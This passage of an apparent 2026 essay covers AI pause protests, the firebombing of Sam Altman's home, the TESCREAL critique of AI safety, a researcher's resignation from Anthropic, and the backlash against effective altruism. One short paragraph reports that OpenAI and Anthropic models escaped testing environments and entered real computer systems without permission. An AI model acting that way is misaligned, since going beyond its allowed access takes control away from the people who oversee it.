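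Trazzi's demand was well designed to put pressure on executives. AI companies often say they can't stop because their competitors would carry on, but this promise would apply only if the competitors stopped too, so an executive who refused to make it would need another excuse. Stop The AI Race pointed out that Hassabis had already said at Davos in January that he was open to a conditional pause. Anthropic later came close to making the promise. *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026) quotes the company's research institute as writing that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did so. Trazzi replied that expecting to do something isn't the same as committing to it.

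Even if every company promised to stop once all the others had stopped, they could all keep that promise and continue training models. Somebody would still have to set a date and check that everyone had complied. Trazzi told Campbell he thought people could enforce the conditional pause once everyone had agreed to it.

The second march, on 11 July, went from OpenAI to Anthropic. Trazzi expected about 200 people from 13 groups. He quoted Scott Alexander's forecast that about half would come from "our conspiracy", meaning the safety community, and half from "random anti-data-center-type groups". Alexander added that it basically had to work this way.

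The narrow demand helped because people could support it without agreeing on why AI was dangerous. It mentioned neither extinction nor superintelligence, and left open how long a pause should last. The novelist Robin Sloan went on the July march although he wasn't sure the danger was existential. He thought people needed years to make sense of a technology nobody really understood, and he liked the "elegance" of a demand that companies could actually meet. He did not want to outlaw language models, and wrote that he would not have joined a march against AI in general.

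Safety supporters needed some persuading to join the march. *You should come to The AI Protest*, a post on the effective altruists' forum, warned them that they would meet people who worried about water use or refused to use AI at all, and might hear chants they disliked. It argued that the march was still about a conditional pause, and that if they stayed at home, only the distracting messages would be left. The post appealed especially to employees of AI companies, because they could say that they were building these systems and still wanted them slowed down, which the nurses, artists and climate campaigners on the march could not.

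Sloan estimated the crowd, which included a marching band, in the low hundreds. About as many people had come in London, where the groups brought a long list of concerns, so the narrow demand did not obviously attract more people. Like the 2023 pause letter, the demand offered little to anyone mainly concerned with existing products, though opponents of data centres may have reasoned that companies would build fewer data centres if they stopped training larger models.

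| Date and place | Demand | Groups | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025, San Francisco | Permanent ban on AGI | Stop AI | 3 arrests |
| Summer 2025, London | Google DeepMind should keep its safety commitments | PauseAI | A few dozen |
| September 2025, San Francisco and London | Stop the race to AGI | Individual hunger strikers | 3 |
| 28 February 2026, London | Company heads should publicly back a pause | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug, Assemble, Mad Youth Organise and others | About 300 |
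| 21 March 2026, San Francisco | Each company head should promise to pause if all the others do | Stop the AI Race, PauseAI, Stop AI, QuitGPT, Humans First and others | Estimates from dozens to a couple of hundred |
| 11 July 2026, San Francisco | The same | 13 groups | Low hundreds |
| 18 July 2026, 42 US states | Openness about data centres, protection of the environment, union jobs | Data centre opponents of left and right | 142 separate protests |

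The last row shows how much larger the movement could be. A week after Trazzi's second march, opponents of data centres held protests in 42 states. Texas had the most, with 18, and California had 8, according to The Daily Signal's *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* (2026). But some of the organisers did not support even a moratorium on data centres, so not all the protesters can be counted as supporters of a halt to AI.

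### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Between the two San Francisco marches, the movement faced questions after somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in the city early on 10 April 2026. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to break the glass doors with a chair. Officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had also written online about the risk of extinction from AI.

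Moreno-Gama had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server, and PauseAI said none explicitly called for violence. Stop AI said he had joined its online forum and asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. When somebody answered with a firm yes, he stopped posting. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

An attempt to broaden Stop AI's appeal had already helped to cause a crisis within the group. In the autumn of 2025 it elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, known as Yakko, who thought people shut down when they were too frightened and began to broaden the group's message beyond extinction. Hall told KALW (2026) that apart from their shared goal of protecting humanity from superintelligence, the members "don't actually agree on everything else". Kirchner apparently saw the new message as a retreat. According to Morgan (2026), he walked out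 of a planning meeting in November, came back to ask for the group's money, and hit Hall several times when he didn't get it. Hall said that Kirchner told him "the non-violence ship has sailed for me".

Stop AI expelled Kirchner, and he disappeared. A member of the group then warned the police that he might be a danger to people at AI companies, and OpenAI locked down its offices. Kirchner was still missing the following April. The group continued to broaden its message to include surveillance, autonomous weapons and lost jobs. Members of Extinction Rebellion advised it on looking after its own people. Kaufmyn, who sat on Stop AI's leadership council, told Morgan that for her the campaign was about corporations "running the world".

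An attack like the one in April gives cautious organisations a good reason to stay away. Valerie Sizemore, a Stop AI leader, told Goldman that some members were anxious about the association, though she thought it made nonviolent campaigning more important. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who follows both groups critically, argued that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing people who want regulation or a pause with those who want to destroy technology by force.

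The attack does not seem to have broken up the coalition. Neither Goldman nor Transformer named an ally that had withdrawn over it, and 13 groups signed up for the July march. But there would be no record of a charity or union that quietly decided not to get involved.

Many people outside the AI world were not shocked by the attack. Some joked about it on social media, and one asked where to donate to the suspect's bail fund. Transformer took their reaction as evidence of widespread anger at AI executives that no organisation had channelled into politics.

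### The argument for ordinary people

Transformer argued that the safety movement needs "normies", meaning people with no connection to the AI world. For years safety advocates had preferred to talk to researchers, executives and officials in private, partly because they feared that publicity would speed up the AI race. The companies raced anyway, and they could spend far more on lobbying than the advocates could. Alex McCoy of Humans First said that the movement would never match the industry's power unless it allied with groups that could bring in large numbers of people.

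Opinion research supports part of this case. A 2025 report by the Seismic Foundation found that existential risk ranked last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group, and that women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men, although few women worked in technical AI safety. A movement that talks only about extinction is therefore focusing on the AI risk that worries the public least. John Sherman, who runs a podcast and campaigns about extinction, said he was willing to take "side roads" through children's safety and data centres to reach people.

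Sherman's career also shows why professionals are wary of populists. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety hired him to engage the public. It parted ways with him about two weeks later, when recordings surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the labs down. He said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI development down.

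The commentator Anton Leicht objected to the whole plan. He feared that a movement that took up every grievance would drop extinction risk, the one issue that safety advocates had a special duty to raise. He also argued that crowd-pleasing measures often make bad policy. He thought the movement's best assets were its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run campaign could lose both. McCoy replied that Congress would legislate on AI regardless, and that the groups that took part would shape the result.

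Leicht's worry is reasonable for legislation, where drafters have to decide what to include. Even Sanders's plan, which mentioned extinction, gave it little prominence among many other concerns. The worry is less convincing for a march like Trazzi's, where the demand stayed the same regardless of who joined.

Readers of Transformer raised other objections. One feared that an alliance with left-wing activists would make AI a partisan issue while Republicans held the White House. Conservatives helped organise the data centre protests, which suggests that this is avoidable. Another reader rejected the advice to "center the most impacted", because extinction would affect everyone equally. That is true, but lost jobs and deepfakes affect some people more than others, and the people they have already harmed have the strongest motive to turn up to protests.

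### Whether effective altruism or longtermism kept people away

In November 2025, Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* listed Torres among the most prominent supporters of Stop AI. Torres had appeared on the first episode of the group's podcast, posted a photograph in a Stop AI T-shirt, and until recently displayed the stop sign its supporters use on social media. Torres also denounced Kirchner's alleged conduct.

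Stop AI was at least as frightened of extinction as any group that Torres had criticised, but it wanted a permanent ban and was hostile to effective altruists. In February 2025 one of its protesters jumped on stage at an effective altruism conference and called the speaker, the chair of a trust that helps govern Anthropic, a murderer. The group also criticised Yudkowsky online. Transformer did not report Torres's reasons for supporting Stop AI, but the choice fits Torres's objection to people who want AGI later, once it is safe. The critique seems to have influenced which anti-extinction group Torres allied with, without ruling out all such groups.

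Other campaigners against superintelligence also attacked effective altruism. ControlAI, which lobbies British politicians about extinction risk, devoted more than 500 words of its strategy document to criticising Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving. Elmore came from the effective altruism movement and became increasingly critical of it. *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, a post on the movement's forum, calls working at an AI lab "evil" and says that PauseAI "is not an ideology" but a coalition of all kinds of people who think a pause would be good.

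The recorded objections from the other side are mainly about hype. The unhappy marcher in London complained about "doomer" rhetoric and did not mention longtermism, though the unexplained "few reasons" could have included it. Shaastra's *Pause before you leap* (2026) reports that PauseAI's detractors call its fears paranoia and accuse it of exaggerating what AI can do. Some of the resentment is toward effective altruists as people. A former Biden official told Politico that on the left in Washington "they think EAs are the devil", but didn't name an organisation that had refused to work with them. Two of Transformer's readers complained that safety groups made newcomers feel crazy or inferior if they did not share the fear of doom.

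Pull the Plug shared a march with PauseAI UK in London, although PauseAI UK's funding might have been an obstacle. PauseAI's global organisation paid all of PauseAI UK's costs, and the global organisation's largest funder was the institute that Gebru and her co-authors had called longtermist in 2023. Trade unions' willingness to join such protests is harder to judge. Trazzi did not name a union among the groups at his March demonstration, but that may only be because nobody had asked them.

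In May 2026, with support from Gebru's institute, DAIR, a team that included the journalist Karen Hao launched *The AI Resist List*, a database of people around the world who oppose the AI industry. Its front page describes today's large generative systems as "rooted in profoundly disturbing ideologies" whose goal is to replace humans with machines. This is close to the TESCREAL critique, but it targets the systems and the companies that build them, not people campaigning for a pause.

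*The World Is Already Resisting AI* (Molnar, 2026) describes some of the entries. Kenyan data workers have formed an association with nearly 900 members. A union in Japan got IBM to settle a dispute over the AI it used to help set wages. In a Chilean town short of water, residents spent 12 hours answering 25,000 questions by hand on a website that looked like a chatbot, to make users think about what they were giving up. Most of these people wanted something from a particular employer, company or local authority, and a promise from Altman to pause if his rivals did would not have met those demands. That gave them enough reason to campaign separately, even if they had never heard of longtermism.

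## The critique in the autumn 2026 dispute over AI safety

The marches of spring and summer drew a few hundred people each. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). His warning made human extinction an ordinary subject of political argument and revived the question of whose interests such warnings serve. This time, many of the people asking that question opposed any regulation of AI.

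### Coxon's resignation

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". In his account, many people at OpenAI did not understand how much was at stake, while people at Anthropic did but felt they had to build superintelligence first because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. He thought nobody should launch such a gamble "from a private company's Slack" (its internal chat). He hoped American labs would agree to slow down together, and said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

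Coxon expected to be accused of hype and denied it, saying that executives who sounded calm in the press expressed fear in private. Kanchwala reported in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that he left two months before he would have received his stock options. That is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, though he could still be wrong about the risk.

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, called Coxon correct and said the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more, though accounts differ on whether he meant by 2030 or within ten years. Amodei wrote that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and then published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. *I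 Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post, concluded that the two men had never disagreed about the facts. The exchange looked like proof to anyone who already suspected that the companies and their critics belonged to the same group.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and got into real computer systems without permission. Coxon counted an attack on Hugging Face, where Margaret Mitchell works, among the warning shots. Incidents like these could have given AI safety and AI ethics activists a common cause, because an ethicist does not need to believe in superintelligence to want somebody held responsible for a break-in.

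### Whether alignment means replacing humanity

Torres responded with a series of essays. *AI Safety, Explained*, published on 23 September, argued that the field's ultimate aims are "broadly pro-extinctionist" and based this claim on a definition.

Torres's argument starts with the computer scientist Bill Joy, who proposed in 2000 giving up whole areas of research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because he considered them too dangerous. Bostrom and Yudkowsky could not accept this, Torres writes, because without those technologies there would be no posthuman future. Under the definition of existential risk that Bostrom published in 2002, never building the technology would be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would lose its posthuman potential. Alignment researchers try to prevent superintelligence from causing such a catastrophe. Torres concludes that an "aligned" superintelligence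 is therefore one that delivers the posthuman utopia, and that our species would disappear in the process.

The essay limits the charge to AI safety "as traditionally conceived" by researchers such as Yudkowsky, which allows for people who work on safety today but do not share the aims it criticizes. Readers could easily miss this limit because the essay opens with Coxon's resignation and attributes the publicity to "TESCREAL folks".

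Even for the traditional field, the definition is not enough to support Torres's argument. Suppose a superintelligence cures most diseases and then obeys an instruction to leave people as they are. It is aligned in the ordinary sense, because it has done what its makers intended. It has produced no posthumans, but it has not caused an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, because later generations could still choose to become posthuman. Avoiding a permanent loss of potential is a much weaker requirement than building a utopia.

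A posthuman future also doesn't have to mean human extinction. One guest at the imaginary party in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?* would let people become digital if they wished and let everyone else live in peace. Torres thinks this would not last and our species would almost certainly die out. That may be right, since ordinary people would have little power against far more capable beings, but it is a forecast that needs its own evidence and doesn't follow from a definition from 2002.

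Torres makes a stronger case about the people who would choose an AI system's goals. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres cites Musk's remark that humanity is a "biological bootloader" for digital superintelligence, a small program whose only job is to start a bigger one. An alignment technique that worked perfectly would be alarming in the hands of someone who believed this. A labour organiser who does not want employers to have a perfectly obedient machine can make the same complaint without tracing anybody's ideas to the Extropians.

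Torres also objects to the term "AI successionism", which Häggström and the journalist Sigal Samuel have used for the belief that AI is humanity's rightful heir. *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) argues that the term hides a larger group, who oppose handing the world to machines but want us to be replaced by posthumans who are transformed versions of ourselves. The distinction is useful, but Torres then calls both groups pro-extinctionist. Most people would want to know whether anyone dies against their will before using the word "extinction", and someone who would let machines kill everyone poses a very different threat from someone who hopes her grandchildren will be free to upload their minds.

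The current demands of safety advocates give the charge little support. Coxon's thread warns that AI "could kill us all" and does not mention posthumans. The 2025 superintelligence statement would let the public refuse the technology indefinitely, and Stop AI wants a permanent ban. Hendrycks (2026), the director of the Center for AI Safety, made an accusation similar to Torres's in *Suicidal Compassion*. He warned that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it. The essay, published the day after Coxon resigned, supports Torres's claim that such people exist, but it makes it hard to call their hopes the aim of AI safety as a whole.

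Torres could answer that Coxon asked only for a temporary ban. That request fits the prediction that safety advocates want a halt now and superintelligence later, and the thread includes no proposal for what should follow the ban. But the request fits many other views equally well, including that of someone who would accept any halt they could get.

A few people do hold the belief that Torres attributes to the field. On 30 November the LessWrong user wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, called never developing superintelligence "a fate worse than even a moderate existential risk". The post's argument is that AI progress depends on investors' momentum, so a pause would probably become a long winter from which the field might not recover. The site's readers gave the post a low score. It was also an argument against PauseAI, since a person who thinks that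 missing the posthuman future would be the real catastrophe has a strong reason to oppose a halt.

### Critics on the left

Maréchal wanted the critique to reach beyond the small circle of scholars and journalists who used it. In an essay for Tech Policy Press, published nine days after the resignation, she admitted that until 2025 she too had dismissed the ideas as too far-fetched to be worth her time. She changed her mind because the people who hold them had gained power. She described two sets of beliefs, the "AI cult" and the anti-democratic Dark Enlightenment, as the main parts of what she and others call technofascism. Some of her peers in civil society had told her they found the acronym TESCREAL off-putting, and she was happy to use other terms as long as people discussed the beliefs.

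Maréchal's evidence is mostly about Musk, including his attempts to buy elections, the hate speech he spreads and the aid programmes he helped destroy. This is a serious case against letting one man control a powerful technology, and it doesn't depend on whether he hopes to upload his mind. Her account of what the believers expect is less careful. She describes superintelligence as sentient, omniscient and omnipotent, whereas Coxon claimed only that AI systems would soon outdo people at hacking and research and would acquire real power. Even if she is right that no godlike AI is coming, that doesn't settle whether Coxon's claim is true.

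Her choice of enemies is also at odds with her politics. Someone who shares her opinion of Musk should want his next model stopped, and Coxon's temporary ban would stop it.

Josh Marshall, founder of the liberal news site Talking Points Memo, noticed the same overlap of people without using the acronym. *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, published on the site on 6 October, begins by describing an industry that calls AI essential and inevitable while also saying it may exterminate everyone within two or three years. Marshall found rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists everywhere, both among the people building AI and among those warning about it. He called them the "REL nexus" because he knew of no better name.

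Marshall's name keeps three of the seven ideologies and drops transhumanism and the three movements closest to it. It describes the people in the debate better than TESCREAL does, and it carries no accusation of eugenics. It also loses Torres's explanation that the same people are on both sides because they once hoped for the same future.

The third of these writers, Greenwood (2026), used drone regulation as a model for AI in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*. The United States regulated drones through a long, dull process run by aviation safety experts and engineers. Greenwood asked readers to imagine that the country had instead paid recent graduates and eccentric bloggers to worry about superintelligent dogs growing thumbs and flying drones at people.

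By September 2026 models had already escaped from their makers' tests, so the danger was not as silly as the dogs in the joke. The comparison with aviation is more helpful, but drone regulators could draw on decades of experience with aircraft, and nobody has that much experience with AI agents. Many of the people who know most about how the newest models behave work for the companies or used to, so a regulator would have to hire some of them. It would also need Greenwood's engineers in khaki trousers to check their work.

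### The attack from people who want no regulation

Opponents of regulation had also begun to criticize effective altruism. In mid-September a Pentagon account on X posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the White House reposted it. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) includes similar remarks from officials. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission, and his under secretary for research, Emil Michael, called its ideology dangerous.

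Effective altruism is an easy target for such officials. In a 2024 survey of the movement, 70 per cent of respondents leaned left, about 69 per cent were men and 75 per cent were white, with an average age of 32. Forlini reported a worry that the attacks could break up the emerging agreement on AI rules. The attacks did not reassure the public. A Politico poll found that 63 per cent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

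Some of the attacks resemble the ethicists' own. Sankar (2026), in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, described a fight over who controls the future, involving overlapping institutions and fortunes, and compared effective altruists to Lenin's vanguard, a small group that claims a special right to make others comply. Torres has also objected to a few people deciding everyone's future. But Shyam Sankar is the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells AI software to the military, and he complains that the movement wants to restrict access to AI.

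On 22 September, Matthew Petti went further in the libertarian magazine Reason, using the acronym and citing Torres for the idea that the labs and the doomers share a vision of the future and a set of philosophical assumptions. Petti argued that these assumptions were making AI less safe. He said that would-be regulators, including the heads of AI companies, wanted to leave the technology to an unaccountable monopoly, and that a ban on uncontrolled research would stop the public from understanding AI and building defences against it. His main example was the scenario *AI 2027*. In its happier ending, the American government merges the AI labs under presidential control, and a benevolent AI eventually runs a world government.

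Petti's fear of monopoly is close to what Gebru and her co-authors wrote in 2023 about concentrated power. It is a good objection to a licensing system that large companies can afford and small ones can't, but a weaker one to a halt on training the largest models, which would stop the leading companies first. Petti's position is a larger difficulty for Torres, because Petti accepted much of Torres's account of the movement and drew nearly the opposite conclusion about policy. Torres thinks nobody should build superintelligence, while Petti thinks no authority should decide who may do research on it, and the history of the seven ideologies doesn't show which of them is right.

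Tyler Johnston thought much of this backlash came from the industry. He founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for AI companies to behave more safely, so he was a party to the dispute. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), he used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets, picked out dozens of accounts that promoted the attacks, and sorted their posts into nine lines of argument. One was that effective altruism was a "doomer cult", another that AI safety was tied to the "woke left", and a third that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. Each became much more common right after Coxon resigned.

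Johnston attributed much of the activity to connected accounts, including those of the White House, the All-In podcast, the industry-linked political groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of their advocacy. He also found active critics with no known industry ties, and a few on the left who dismissed safety fears as industry hype.

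The funding links in the study are relevant, but the evidence for a campaign is weaker. Johnston searched for particular attacks and then examined the accounts that made them, so his sample can't show what share of all criticism the industry produced. One would also expect a sudden rise in criticism after a post with 173 million views if thousands of people had reacted independently. The same caution applies to Torres's suspicion that TESCREAL people coordinated the publicity for Coxon. Johnston concedes that many well-funded groups promote warnings about AI and that these groups also deserve scepticism.

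By late September an ethicist who disliked effective altruism had some unexpected company.

| Critic | Complaint | What the critic wants |
|---|---|---|
| Torres | Traditional AI safety aims at a posthuman future | No superintelligence |
| Maréchal | A cult of billionaires wants to make people superfluous | Civil society to resist the AI companies |
| Greenwood | Eccentrics with a fantasy get the money and attention | Ordinary regulation by experienced experts |
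| Reason | Fear of superintelligence creates a monopoly | Freedom to do AI research |
| Sankar | A self-appointed vanguard restricts access to AI | Wide access to AI |
| Trump administration | Effective altruism obstructs American dominance | No slowdown |

These critics differ in whether they want limits on AI companies. If effective altruism disappeared, Torres, Maréchal and Greenwood would still want limits, while Reason, Sankar and the administration would still oppose them but would have lost a convenient argument. Ethicists who criticize the movement can make their criticism harder for opponents of regulation to use by saying at the same time what they want done about the companies.

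*The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide to the factions for NPR, described a range of competing voices and ideologies instead of two sides. NPR illustrated it with Gebru, Amodei, Hinton, Bannon, Fei-Fei Li and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI. Gebru and Sacks both distrust warnings of extinction, but she wants companies held accountable for what they build, and he has fought state laws that would do that. Hinton and Bannon have little in common politically, yet both signed the 2025 statement against superintelligence. Li opposed SB 1047, which Hinton supported. Amodei fears the technology that his company sells. No one could have guessed from these people's views on effective altruism alone which laws they would support.

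### Effective altruism and Anthropic's money

In September, Torres predicted in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026) that Anthropic's stock market listing would send billions of dollars to effective altruism. A picture in BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief says claims that he wants humans to ‘surrender’ to AI* (2026) shows Amodei and his colleagues ringing the Nasdaq opening bell on 19 November.

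On the same day, AI Frontiers, the magazine that had published Hendrycks's essay, ran Connor Williams's *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026). Williams argued that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI, and that humanists should take the lead instead. Four days later, the socialist magazine Jacobin published *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), which complained that money meant for distant strangers increasingly went to other effective altruists. The article noted that Manifund, a fundraising body in the movement, had hired Caroline Ellison, who was convicted of fraud after the collapse of FTX.

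If a safety charity's donors hold Anthropic shares, the charity has a conflict of interest, because a successful campaign to halt Anthropic's next model would shrink the charity's budget. This could affect even honest staff, who might find, year after year, that proposals for better testing seem more realistic than proposals for a halt. The charity could reduce the problem by asking donors to sell their shares before giving and by publishing their names.

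This argument is better than the one from eugenics because people can check it. An investigator could list the charities, trace their donors' holdings and compare what each group demands, and would probably find differences. PauseAI's largest funder, the Future of Life Institute, has campaigned for a pause and a ban. ControlAI has publicly attacked the movement's biggest donor. Coxon gave up his stock options to call for restraint. So Williams's charge fits some of the movement's institutions better than it fits people who fear extinction in general.

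Williams shares Torres's suspicion of the movement, and argues that if effective altruists can't be trusted to stop superintelligence, people who care about ordinary human beings should organise to do it themselves. Torres (2026) was planning an organisation too, and in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* announced an as yet unnamed institute that would explain the dangers of these ideologies to the young progressives who had just won seats in Congress.

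Torres and Williams are closer to each other than either is to Maréchal. Maréchal thinks superintelligence is made up, so a movement to ban it would seem to her to oppose something that doesn't exist. Torres regards the attempt to build it as a grave and immediate danger to humanity. Humanists like Williams could therefore ask Congress for the same ban as Torres's institute, although Torres might first want to know whether they would ever lift it.

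### Handing decisions to AI

Less than a week later, the second part of Williams's charge became news. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios on 25 November, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, eventually hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Mills also cited Amodei's earlier remarks about giving life-critical decisions to AI. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, warned against a "handover" of society, and Altman warned against losing "agency and control". Anthropic replied that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

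Amodei answered the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*), and said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He opposed government by AI, but thought that giving AI more independence in particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, would often save lives. He added that it might make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI to protect jobs, and to limit how far AI can develop more powerful systems by itself. He also accused rival executives of "vibes-based" positioning (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

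He had some reason to, since Altman and Wang are also trying to build superintelligence, and an executive can praise human control without changing anything about the next model. Amodei at least named some limits, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) pointed out that he did not address his earlier remarks. His staff may also hold different views.

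The line between governing and doing a job is also hard to draw in the cases that worry ethicists most. Albania gave its chatbot minister both a task and a share of government, and software that decides who gets a benefit or a prison visit has both too. At Amodei's own company, Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the code in September and speeds up work on its successor. Each of these is a job, but together such jobs could leave people approving decisions they no longer understand. Gebru and Bender were asking who answers for automated decisions long before anybody at Anthropic discussed a handover, so the two sides shared this worry.

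Amodei's denial answers Williams more directly than it answers Torres. A person can refuse to let AI rule and still hope that people will use it to become something other than human, which is what the group Torres described in October wants. Amodei's prediction about mind uploading is compatible with that hope. In November, a New York Times profile that Torres quoted at length traced Amodei's interest to a 2007 conversation at Princeton with a visiting friend about Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*.

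Torres found the same book at about the same time. It persuaded Torres that superintelligence and posthumanity were inevitable, and ten years later Torres worked as a research assistant on its sequel. Torres has since rejected all of these ideas. What Amodei now says and builds is therefore better evidence about him than what he read as a student.
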